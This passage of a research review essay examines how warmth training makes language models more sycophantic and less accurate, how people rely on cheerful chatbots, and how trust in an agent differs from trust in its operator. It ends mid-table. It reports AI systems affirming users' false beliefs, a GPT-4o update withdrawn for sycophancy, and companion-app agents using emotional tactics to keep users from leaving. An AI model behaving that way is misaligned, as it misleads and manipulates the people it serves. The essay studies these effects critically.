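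The paper's other headline figure, that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm wrong beliefs, is a relative increase. When the user stated a wrong belief, the original models were wrong about 24% of the time. The warm models were wrong 11 points more often, or about 35% of the time, which is roughly 45% more errors.

### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations.

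Four of the five models scored about as well after warmth training as before on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. A general loss of knowledge or reasoning ability is therefore unlikely in those four, and a developer who ran only these standard tests would have missed the problem. The fifth model, Llama-8b, fell from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU.

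A general loss of safeguards is not a good explanation for the warm models' lower accuracy either. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, which might make it more likely to promote conspiracy theories, but the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

Shorter replies could also have explained the higher error rate, since they have less room for the right answer. Warm replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals. After the researchers adjusted for length, warmth training still added 6.99 percentage points to the error rate.

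The most important control was "cold" fine-tuning. GPT-4o rewrote the same conversations to be concise, direct and unemotional, and the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewritten versions. Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning on these conversations is not enough by itself to cause the loss of accuracy. But the control doesn't completely isolate warmth, because learning to be direct may improve answers. Llama-70b's accuracy on plain questions rose from 78% to 85% after cold training, and a gain like that could hide some damage from the fine-tuning.

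Finally, the researchers asked for warmth in the system prompt instead of fine-tuning the models. In the earlier version of the paper, Qwen-32b's accuracy fell by about 4 points on plain questions and 9 when the user stated a wrong belief. Llama-70b gained 4 points on plain questions and lost accuracy on only three of the 18 message types, all of which included a wrong belief. Its largest loss was about 4 points, when the user was also sad. Prompting for warmth can therefore reduce accuracy, but it doesn't always do so.

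### The same conversations without the warmth

A more neutral control would be to train a model on the same conversations with the replies left unchanged. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, using three models of about 8 billion parameters each and 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. The table gives the average change in the three models' scores.

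| Question set | Trained on unchanged replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7 points | −6 points |
| TriviaQA | −7 points | −7 points |
| MedQA | −5 points | −5 points |

The models lost about as much accuracy without the warm rewriting as with it. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions, rather than warmth.

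This objection is serious but doesn't overturn the original result. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations and only small models, including Llama-8b, the model that lost general knowledge in the first study. They used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, but Ibrahim and colleagues had found hardly any losses on multiple-choice questions. They found the losses in free conversation, where a model can hedge or flatter. The new sycophancy test could also show little added harm from warmth, because the original Llama model already sided with the user 96% of the time. A better test would train the five original models on the unchanged replies and give them the original questions, including those from sad users with wrong beliefs.

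A second experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that tone does matter for honesty. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks. One version had warm replies throughout. The other matched tone to task: direct for mathematics, firm for users' errors, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Training on either version did little harm to performance on the three question sets in the table.

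The difference appeared on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. Uniform warmth lowered the three models' scores by 23, 9 and 13 points. When the tone matched the task, one model's score rose by 20 points and the others fell by 8 and 6. Both versions used the same user messages, so tone is the most likely reason for the difference. Poorly matched training data can evidently harm a small model regardless of the data's tone, and constant warmth can do further harm when a model is pressured to say something false.

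### Why warmth might bring agreement with it

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the link comes from human writing. People soften bad news and tell white lies to protect a relationship, so warm phrases often appear in text where someone avoids contradicting another person. A model trained to produce more of these phrases may also start to avoid contradicting users, even if none of its training examples contain a false statement. It is also possible that people who compared answers during earlier preference training chose the kinder answer over the more accurate one, and that warmth training strengthens what the model learned from those choices.

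Both explanations fit the Hitler example better than they fit ordinary trivia. A trivia question that doesn't suggest an answer gives the model nothing to contradict, yet errors on TriviaQA rose by 4.9 points. Some of the lost accuracy must have another cause, possibly the general damage from fine-tuning that Shi and colleagues describe.

Researchers could test the first explanation by training a model on replies that are warm but openly disagree with the user, as a good therapist might. If the association between warmth and agreement is the cause, the extra sycophancy should shrink or disappear. They could also apply the same warmth training to a model before and after preference training. If the effect were already present in a model that had learned only from ordinary text, the raters could not be its cause. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) traces sycophancy through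 the training stages of open models such as OLMo-3, and warmth could be studied in the same way.

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly. They find a direction in it that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, then shift the activity along or against that direction while the model writes. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), shifting against sycophancy also made replies much less warm, even after the researchers removed the part of the warmth direction that overlapped with sycophancy. This supports the idea that the two traits are connected inside the model.

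However, sycophancy has separable parts. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that pushing three models towards false agreement left flattery and genuine agreement largely unchanged. It may therefore be possible to remove false agreement without losing the kind words, although flattery is not the same as warmth.

### How far the result applies to other chatbots

The five models date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones. GPT-4o's smaller losses might mean that better models lose less accuracy when trained to be warm. But GPT-4o was only one model, and OpenAI's service for fine-tuning it adjusts all the weights, whereas the researchers used a lighter method for the other four.

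Commercial training is also more elaborate. A large developer can reward warmth and accuracy together and test the result before release, although OpenAI still had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that many makers of companion apps will use simple fine-tuning like theirs. They also note that their tests may overstate the problem in everyday use if people rarely disclose something personal, express an emotion and ask a factual question in the same message. Our user might do that, but someone looking up a capital city probably wouldn't.

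Warmth is also much broader than empathy. The rewritten replies had an informal style, reassurance and the tone of a close friend as well as empathy, so the study can't show which of these reduced accuracy. The automatic warmth score doesn't help separate them, because when Shi and colleagues used it to pick the more empathetic of two replies, it agreed with human judges only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The result is therefore little evidence about a model trained only to write sentences like "It sounds as if the waiting is the hardest part", which show understanding without endorsing the user's beliefs.

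### Keeping the warmth without the errors

The simplest remedy is to tell the model when to be warm. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the warm system prompt from the original study, and its score on TriviaQA fell from 73% to 62%. Part of this drop may be due to how the model worded its answers, because the test accepted only answers that matched the expected text. A prompt that asked for warmth on emotional subjects and directness on factual ones raised the score to 75%. But the model's replies to mental health questions were less empathetic with this prompt than with a plain one. GPT-4o-mini seems to have applied the instruction not to add "unnecessary warmth" too broadly.

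Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, found the same tension in current models. They had a language model play a user who argued, pleaded or confided over five messages. They scored eight chatbots separately on sycophancy and on whether they acknowledged the user's feelings accurately and left decisions to the user. A chatbot could therefore say "I can hear how humiliating that was" and reject a false claim without losing marks on either measure.

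The table shows how often two of the chatbots failed under three system prompts.

| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: handling feelings | GPT-6-Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6-Astra: handling feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

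The accuracy prompt nearly eliminated sycophancy but made both chatbots much more likely to ignore or misdescribe what users felt. The combined prompt avoided this problem and still cut sycophancy by more than half, though less than the accuracy prompt did. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the combined prompt with their own scoring rules in mind, so it may work less well elsewhere. They also did not train any model to be warmer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a prompt can undo the damage from warmth training.

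Stronger measures against sycophancy also risk making a model less responsive to correct information from users. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that sycophancy is a faulty version of a useful process, in which a model revises its answers as it learns more from the conversation. A model that gives too little weight to what users say might resist our user's mistaken belief about herbal remedies, but also ignore their correct report that the clinic expects patients to ring for their results.

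## Do people follow a warm agent more when it is wrong?

A warm model's extra mistakes do harm only if users act on them. Trust ratings are a poor guide to whether users do, and experiments that record people's choices give mixed results. In one, people agreed more often with a cheerful chatbot's wrong answers. In another, a cheerful manner made an assistant less persuasive and had no detectable effect on decisions.

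### Trust without reliance, and reliance without trust

Suppose our user asks a chatbot whether a herbal remedy is safe with their prescription. They think the answer has a probability *p* of being right. Checking with a pharmacist would cost *c* in time and trouble, and acting on a wrong answer would cost *L*. Skipping the check makes sense only if the expected loss is smaller than the cost of checking:

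(1 − *p*) × *L* < *c*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *c*/*L*

If a mistake would be ten times as bad as having to make a trip to the pharmacist, the user should accept the answer unchecked only when they are more than 90% sure it is right. A caring manner that raises their confidence from 80% to 85% will raise their score on a trust questionnaire but won't change whether they check.

The reverse can happen at midnight, when the pharmacy is shut and checking means another night without sleep. If *c* rises to a quarter of *L*, the threshold falls to 0.75, and a user who still puts *p* at 0.80 will take the remedy, even though their trust has not changed. Warmth could have the same effect, for instance by making it feel rude or pointless to ask anyone other than the chatbot.

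Few people make this calculation, and some check everything out of habit. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) treats checking as a routine that need not signal distrust. It cites earlier findings that people sometimes give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's, and sometimes abandon an algorithm after seeing it fail, even when it does better than people. How much people rely on advice seems to depend on recent errors and the situation, as well as on any settled level of trust.

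### Six hard questions and a cheerful chatbot

In the most direct test, Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong about half of them. The wrong answers were tempting. For example, when asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, the chatbot named either the Champawat tigress, which is correct, or the *Anopheles* mosquito, which kills by spreading disease. The warm chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one, but worded them more cheerfully. Participants could also question the chatbot, search the web or consult another AI.

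The researchers analysed the choices with a logistic model, which adds up the influences on a choice to give a number *x* and converts it into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

The table shows how much the warm style added to *x* for each outcome.

| Outcome | Effect of the warm style | p |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong | +0.72 | .030 |
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was right | +0.66 | .057 |
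| Choosing the correct answer when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | .347 |
| Choosing the correct answer overall | +0.18 | .225 |
| Opening an ordinary web page | −0.59 | .502 |
| Opening another AI source | +0.24 | .751 |

The first coefficient means that warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer (e<sup>0.72</sup> ≈ 2.05). The 95% confidence interval for this odds ratio runs from 1.08 to 3.9, so the true effect could be trivial or very large. For a participant who was average on the other measures, *x* was −0.60 with the neutral chatbot and 0.12 with the warm one, which gives agreement rates of about 35% and 53%.

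The difference across the whole group was probably smaller, because some participants accepted or rejected nearly everything regardless of style. Allowing for the model's estimates of how much people and questions varied, I estimate that participants accepted about 42% and 51% of wrong answers, and 62% and 69% of right ones.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth had a significant effect only when the chatbot was wrong. But the two coefficients, 0.72 and 0.66, differ by far less than the uncertainty in either. The experiment is better evidence that warmth makes people agree more in general than that it does so specifically when the chatbot is wrong.

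Warmth did not detectably reduce participants' accuracy, which seems odd if warmth led them to accept more of the chatbot's wrong answers. One reason may be that each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest loss.

Two choices in the analysis could have affected the result. The statistical model adjusts for how difficult people thought each question was for the chatbot, which they judged after seeing its answer. If warmth changed that judgement, the coefficient for warmth leaves out part of warmth's effect. The researchers also excluded people who accepted the chatbot's answer to every question and finished in under five minutes. This is sensible quality control, but it may have removed some of the people who relied on the chatbot most.

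### Who checked the answers

Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

General trust in chatbots was the best predictor the researchers measured. With each increase of one standard deviation in trust, about 1.15 points on a seven-point scale, the odds of opening an ordinary web page fell by a factor of about 15. People with more trust were also more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions, which is a weak way of checking its answers. However, the researchers measured trust after the task, so part of the association may arise because people who looked things up and found mistakes then reported less trust.

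People who opened more ordinary web pages were not more accurate. The researchers suggest that people treated a single page that agreed with the chatbot as enough. People who consulted other AI sources did better overall, and those who knew terms such as "token" and "hallucination" did better when the chatbot was wrong.

Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it. Three counted it in the chatbot's favour and four against, including one who noted that it was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". Warmth may therefore influence people without their noticing, although people often don't mention influences they have noticed.

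Learning the right answer seems to help people judge how far to trust an assistant. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. They later followed an assistant with a perfect record 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Participants without that feedback followed the two assistants 38% and 48% of the time, and the researchers regard the assistants as equally persuasive for this group. A user who never finds out whether the herbal advice was right is like the participants without feedback, whatever the chatbot's manner.

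### An assistant that argues with experts

The same team used warmth differently in a second experiment, reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). They asked 407 people in the UK to imagine a city threatened by floods. In the scenario, experts had assessed a new barrier system and recommended setting money aside for its risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they approved the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

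They then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same arguments with everyone, but for some people it added praise and emojis, and for some it explained its points through their job, studies or hobbies. A gardener, for instance, might have read about flood barriers in terms of drainage. Afterwards, everyone made their decision again.

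| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Share of initial approvers who switched to rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.5 points | 60.3% |
| Warm | 4.0 points | 57.5% |
| Neutral and tailored | 4.4 points | 54.2% |
| Warm and tailored | 8.2 points | 56.4% |

Warmth alone made the assistant 7.7 points less persuasive after adjustment for participants' characteristics (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.3), but it made no detectable difference when the explanations were tailored. Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed decisions. More than half of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to any version of the assistant, while 9.5% of those who had first rejected it then approved it.

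These switches show influence but not over-reliance, because the invented budget had no correct level. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered without talking to an assistant, so some people might have changed their minds anyway.

Trust explained almost none of the effect of warmth (−0.007 of a standard deviation, out of a total of −0.157), and the warm and neutral assistants received similar trust ratings. People who were more familiar with AI terms rated the assistant as less honest and more biased, yet they were more likely to end up rejecting the budget, as the assistant had argued they should. Their trust ratings alone would have made them seem harder to influence.

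### A gloomy fundraiser

People's trust in an agent and their behaviour also diverged when it asked for money. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people talk for three minutes with Alex, a chatbot raising funds for an invented wildlife charity. Alex had eight versions, each using language that was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Optimistic versions told success stories, while pessimistic ones dwelt on loss and death and never mentioned hope. Each participant then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

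Donations did not differ significantly among the eight versions (p = .07). Pessimistic versions raised slightly more than optimistic ones, a difference of borderline significance (p = .05), even though people rated them 0.22 points lower for trust and 0.37 points lower for competence. Donations did not differ detectably between the emotional and rational versions.

Across the whole group, each extra point of trust in the chatbot was associated with giving €0.97 more, and each extra point of perceived competence with giving €0.92 more. If those links were causal, the pessimistic versions should have raised about €0.55 less per person (0.22 × 0.97 + 0.37 × 0.92). Designers therefore cannot use a link between trust and behaviour across individuals to predict what will happen if a change of style raises or lowers trust.

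Genç and colleagues suggest that the pessimistic versions made people feel bad and that giving offered some relief. Participants reported feeling worse after talking to them, but the researchers did not test whether this caused the donations. Participants did not give their own money, and donating is different from accepting a factual claim. The experiment also varied the tone of the appeal, not how much concern it expressed for participants' feelings, so it cannot show how empathy affects giving.

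### Why the results differ

The two experiments on warmth conflict less than they seem to. Across the tailored and untailored versions of the flood-barrier assistant, 57.0% of initial approvers switched after talking to a warm assistant and 57.1% after talking to a neutral one. With 291 initial approvers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 points less switching with the warm assistant to 11 points more, which includes the rise of roughly nine points that I estimated for the factual questions. The clearer conflict is that people agreed more with the warm agent in one study but lost less confidence in the experts after talking to it in the other.

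The task may explain this. When someone looks up a fact, a friendly assistant has no obvious motive for giving a wrong answer. The flood-barrier assistant was taking a side, so "Great question" can sound like part of a sales pitch. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the praise may have revealed an intention to persuade, or that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, but they did not test either idea.

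Yet praise does not always put people off. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where advisers also argued for a position, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. But flattery was not randomly assigned, so advisers may have praised people who were already starting to agree.

Uncertainty is another possible explanation. In the factual experiment, people whose searches contradicted the chatbot had to choose between sources, and the researchers think warmth made them more likely to choose the chatbot. But warmth had almost the same effect when the chatbot was right, even though other sources would have agreed with it more often, which counts against this explanation. A better test would vary how strongly other sources disagree with the chatbot.

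Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, showed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan four chatbots with the same health content. The workers most liked the one that spoke through other workers' stories, but they often trusted its incorrect advice. They least liked the one that spoke in the health department's formal voice, which made them pause and cross-check. Both tendencies were stronger when official guidance clashed with conditions on the ground, which further supports the idea that uncertainty plays a role. The two voices differed in authority and storytelling as well as warmth, so warmth may not be the cause.

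### What happens when the words show empathy

The warm chatbots in both experiments were cheerful but did not respond to anyone's feelings, and the neutral versions already seemed fairly warm, scoring 4.78 and 4.49 out of 7. The experiments therefore tested extra cheerfulness and provide little evidence about empathy.

Most experiments that vary empathy itself have measured only people's opinions. Seitz measured trust by questionnaire, as did Kadambi and colleagues. In Liu and Sundar's first experiment, 158 people read a conversation between a chatbot and someone else, so they received no advice to accept or reject.

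Other related studies of reliance do not isolate empathy. *Rel-A.I* (2024) reports that a model's warmth can affect how people rely on the same expression of certainty, as can the subject and their earlier interactions with the model. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes an experiment in which people discussed a personal situation with a model that treated their actions as reasonable and justified, which is endorsement rather than empathy.

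Researchers could easily test this with the system prompts that Shi and colleagues wrote for four levels of empathy, from a plain assistant to one that puts emotional connection first. At the second level, the model may make remarks such as "Good question!" but makes no special effort to give emotional support, much like a cheerful chatbot. At the third, it should acknowledge and validate the user's feelings. Researchers could combine these levels with fixed right and wrong answers to a question that worries the participant, then record whether people accept, check or reject each answer. Comparing the second and third levels would show whether empathy has an effect on reliance beyond that of friendliness.

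### A worked example: from wrong answers to wrong decisions

Warmth can lead to more wrong decisions in two ways, by making a model wrong more often and by making users accept more of its wrong answers. The two multiply:

wrong decisions per 1,000 questions = 1,000 × error rate × rate of accepting wrong answers

The error rates come from Ibrahim and colleagues' results for messages in which the user states a wrong belief, and are about 24% for the original models and 35% after warmth training. The acceptance rates come from the six-question experiment, in which users accepted an estimated 42% of wrong answers from a neutral chatbot and 51% from a warm one. The table also includes the right answers that users accept, using rates of 62% for the neutral chatbot and 69% for the warm one.

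| Per 1,000 questions | Neutral chatbot | Warm style, same error rate | Warm style, higher error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers given | 240 | 240 | 350 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 101 | 122 | 179 |
| Right answers accepted | 471 | 524 | 449 |

If the error rate stays the same, the warm style leads users to accept 21 more wrong answers but also 53 more right ones. Whether this helps users overall depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. At the higher error rate, users accept 78 more wrong answers and 22 fewer right ones than with the neutral chatbot. The extra errors would raise the number of wrong answers accepted from 101 to 147 even if warmth had no effect on acceptance.

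The example illustrates the arithmetic and does not predict results for any real chatbot, because it combines figures from different models and tasks. The error rates come from five models that researchers fine-tuned for warmth, while the acceptance rates come from GPT-4.1 with a prompt and rewritten answers. The effect of warmth on accepting right answers also fell just short of statistical significance. The biggest mismatch is that the error rates apply to users who had already stated a wrong belief, whereas participants in the six-question experiment had stated none. Someone who already thinks herbal remedies never interact with medicines would probably accept a chatbot's agreement more than 51% of the time.

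## Does trust in the agent extend to the company behind it?

A user who relies on a chatbot also relies on its operator, the company or institution that runs it and is responsible for it. The user may have told the chatbot about a biopsy, sleepless nights and friends who won't listen. The operator decides how long to keep those messages, who may read them, what the service costs and whether the same chatbot will be available next month.

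### Three things to trust

| What the user trusts | What the user might think | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's answers | "It's right about the herbal remedy" | Reliable medical information |
| The agent's apparent intentions | "It wants me to be all right" | How it responds when the user's interests and the company's conflict |
| The operator's conduct | "Nobody else will read this" | What the company does with data, money and product changes |

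A kind sentence seems to be evidence for the second belief, but it provides almost no evidence about the third. Two companies could run the same language model with the same caring instructions and give users identical replies, even if one deleted conversations after a week and the other sold them to advertisers.

When someone confides in another person, the listener is usually also the one who keeps the secret, so it makes sense to choose someone who seems kind. With a chatbot, the company keeps the data, but the user sees only the chatbot. Fan and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may mistake a chatbot's empathy for genuine responsibility and underestimate the privacy risks of confiding in it. The timing also encourages users to confide, because relief is immediate, while any misuse of the data comes later and they may never learn of it.

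In Fan and colleagues' survey of Chinese students, those who worried more about privacy trusted AI mental health services less and were less inclined to use them. Fan and colleagues also describe a study in which perceived empathy was associated with more trust in generative AI and, through that trust, with more willingness to disclose information. Both results concern what people say they would do, and people who report privacy worries may still confide in a chatbot.

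People can also disclose more without trusting more, as they did with the robot that paraphrased their answers. So when users confide in a chatbot, its operator can't conclude that they have judged the company to be safe.

### Satisfied customers

Companies often hope that an empathetic chatbot will improve their reputation. *Emotional artificial intelligence* (Rohden and Espartel, 2026) tested part of this idea in three experiments. People read a short exchange with a chatbot that was tracking a parcel, booking a restaurant or booking a hotel room for a wedding anniversary. The neutral chatbot wrote, for example, "Your reservation for the suite is confirmed". The empathetic one first said that the suite was a great choice for celebrating the moment.

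| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Participants | Satisfaction: neutral | Satisfaction: empathetic | Would recommend: neutral | Would recommend: empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel | 108 | 3.44 | 3.97 | 3.37 | 3.73 |
| Restaurant | 185 | 4.05 | 4.35 | 3.75 | 4.13 |
| Hotel | 286 | 3.69 | 3.99 | 3.47 | 3.90 |

All six differences were statistically significant. Recommending a hotel to friends involves some confidence in the hotel, so goodwill towards the chatbot seems to have partly extended to the business. But Rohden and Espartel did not ask whether people trusted the business. They measured trust in AI to check that the groups were alike, and found no significant difference in any of the experiments. Participants answered after reading the exchange, so the empathetic wording did not detectably raise their trust in AI.

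The wording was more friendly than empathetic, since nobody in these stories was upset. Nothing went wrong either, and the business didn't ask customers to do anything risky. A customer could be pleased with the booking and still refuse to let the hotel store a passport scan.

Crolic and colleagues found that a human-like chatbot could make angry customers think less of a company, but that chatbot expressed no empathy. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an American experiment in which people reported less trust in physicians whose profiles mentioned AI-assisted diagnosis, and were less inclined to seek their help. So the use of AI can affect trust in the people responsible for it, though this experiment did not vary empathy either. None of these studies compared an empathetic agent with a neutral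 one and separately measured users' trust in the operator's honesty with data, money or product changes. The best available evidence on that comes from cases in which operators did something their users disliked.

### Koko: good messages and doubtful consent

Koko is a service where people ask other users for emotional support. In a brief test that became public in January 2023, it let helpers generate replies with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Gizmodo reported that helpers could edit, send or reject each reply, and that the test involved 30,000 AI-assisted messages. About 4,000 people received support this way.

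Accounts differ on whether recipients knew a bot had co-written the messages. Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, told Gizmodo Australia that they knew, because Koko explained this when they joined and labelled each message "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reports that users appeared to have had no warning beforehand.

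In a Twitter thread quoted by IFLScience, Morris wrote that people rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those written by humans alone, and response times halved. Koko still ended the test within days. "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work", he wrote, adding that simulated empathy feels "weird, empty".

These statements are hard to reconcile because, if recipients knew from the start, it is unclear what they later learned. If they didn't know, the high ratings came from people who had not agreed to the test. Perhaps they had seen the label without understanding it. According to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023), Morris had no official data to share, so nobody outside the company can check how ratings changed. Koko also did not report any measure of trust in the company.

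The public criticism was mostly about whether Koko had told vulnerable people enough, rather than how well the messages read. It shows that people can accept that a message is well written and still condemn the organisation that sent it. Many of the critics were onlookers, though, so their anger doesn't show what Koko's users felt.

### Replika: a companion that changed overnight

Users of Replika, a companion app sold as "The AI companion who cares", can be very attached to it. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 101 users from Reddit forums. On average, they felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. They also rated it above a close friend for being there when things go wrong. These were enthusiasts, so typical users are probably less attached.

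On 3 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted now replied "let's change the subject". Users reportedly did not know why or how long the change would last. On 24 March the company let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

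De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February.

| Reddit posts | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts per day | 22.9 | 140.9 |
| Positive posts per day | 24.0 | 60.1 |
| Posts mentioning "refund" | 0.10% | 3.30% |
| Posts with terms linked to mental health problems | 0.13% | 0.65% |

Posting quadrupled overall, so the daily counts exaggerate the change in mood. The share of negative posts rose from about 25% to 38%, with no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022. The software that sorted the posts made mistakes. When two of the researchers read 100 posts labelled sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 60 linked the sadness to changes in the writer's Replika.

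The researchers did not measure trust in the company, but the posts suggest that users blamed it. Words such as "refund", "company" and "subscription" appeared in some of the most negative posts, while many people wrote about the old Replika with affection and nostalgia. Users seem to have felt that the company had taken their companion from them. Their attachment to the agent did not stop them from blaming the company, and probably made them angrier.

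To test cause and effect, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that either left the companion unchanged or made it turn cold and reject attempts to spend time together. Some participants also read that the company would let them return to the original version.

| Expected mourning, 0 to 100 | No way back | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Companion becomes cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |
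| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |

The option reduced mourning when the companion had changed, but not to the level seen when nothing had changed. It increased mourning when nothing had changed, perhaps because the operator's reassurance made people suspect a hidden difference.

Users can experience even an improvement as a loss. In another experiment, users imagined that their companion could now talk with thousands more people at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. They agreed that the new version was technically more capable, but their expected mourning was 40.0, compared with 13.9 when nothing changed. The companion's affection had led them to believe they were special to it, and the upgrade contradicted that belief.

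### GPT-4o: the same company, a different model

For 451 days, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, a general assistant rather than a companion app. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. After protests under the hashtag #keep4o, the company restored it for paying subscribers within days.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts during the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Some people believed their companion existed only in this model. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Another told OpenAI's chief executive that removing it was a "really great way to lose our trust forever".

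Lai also looked at what turned complaints into demands for rights. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also demanded rights such as choice or consent, compared with about 15% of the other posts. Expressions of grief and betrayal were no more common in those 31 posts. The sample is small, but it suggests that people had two separate complaints, that they had lost something they cared about and that the company had not asked them.

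The dispute continued after the model came back. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September an OpenAI executive confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI had presented lower "emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's safety improvements. A change meant to protect users could therefore look to them like interference in a private conversation.

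On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model earlier because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its conversational style. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), the company said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

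Users in the #keep4o movement praised GPT-4o as trustworthy but questioned whether they could trust OpenAI. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and had a language model sort the 57,419 that were clear enough to interpret. The most common theme was how OpenAI had responded and whether people could trust it (15.3%), followed by experiences with GPT-4o (14.9%). Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust in it, emotional support or the continuity of the relationship.

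People who post under a protest hashtag are the ones who object most, and neither Lai nor Wu measured anyone's trust in OpenAI before the change. The posts therefore can't show how far trust fell, or whether it fell at all among other users. But they show that trust in an agent can differ from trust in its operator, at least among people who care a great deal about the agent.

How the operator handles a change may matter as well as the change itself. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes an analysis of 30 disruptions to AI companions across platforms. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings on Reddit rose immediately after the disruptions, and several of these reactions were worse where users had less support through the transition.

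### When the user says goodbye

An operator's interests can also shape what an agent says in an ordinary conversation. Many companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so their operators gain when people stay longer. The agent's response to a goodbye is therefore a good place to see whose interests it serves, because the user wants to leave.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 11% to 23% of conversations on three systems, and more often in longer conversations. The team then had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two researchers judged the replies.

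Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user in the conversation. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, and Replika's was 31%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never used one. This suggests the tactics are avoidable, but it doesn't prove that the other companies chose them. A language model playing a clingy character might produce such replies without anyone asking for them.

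In the next experiment, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie replied either neutrally or with one of five tactics taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. Another 1,137 people saw only a goodbye and a reply, supposedly from an app made by Companiona, a fictional company. They rated how likely they were to stop using the app and to warn others about it.

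| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Would stop using the app, 0 to 100 | Would warn others, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
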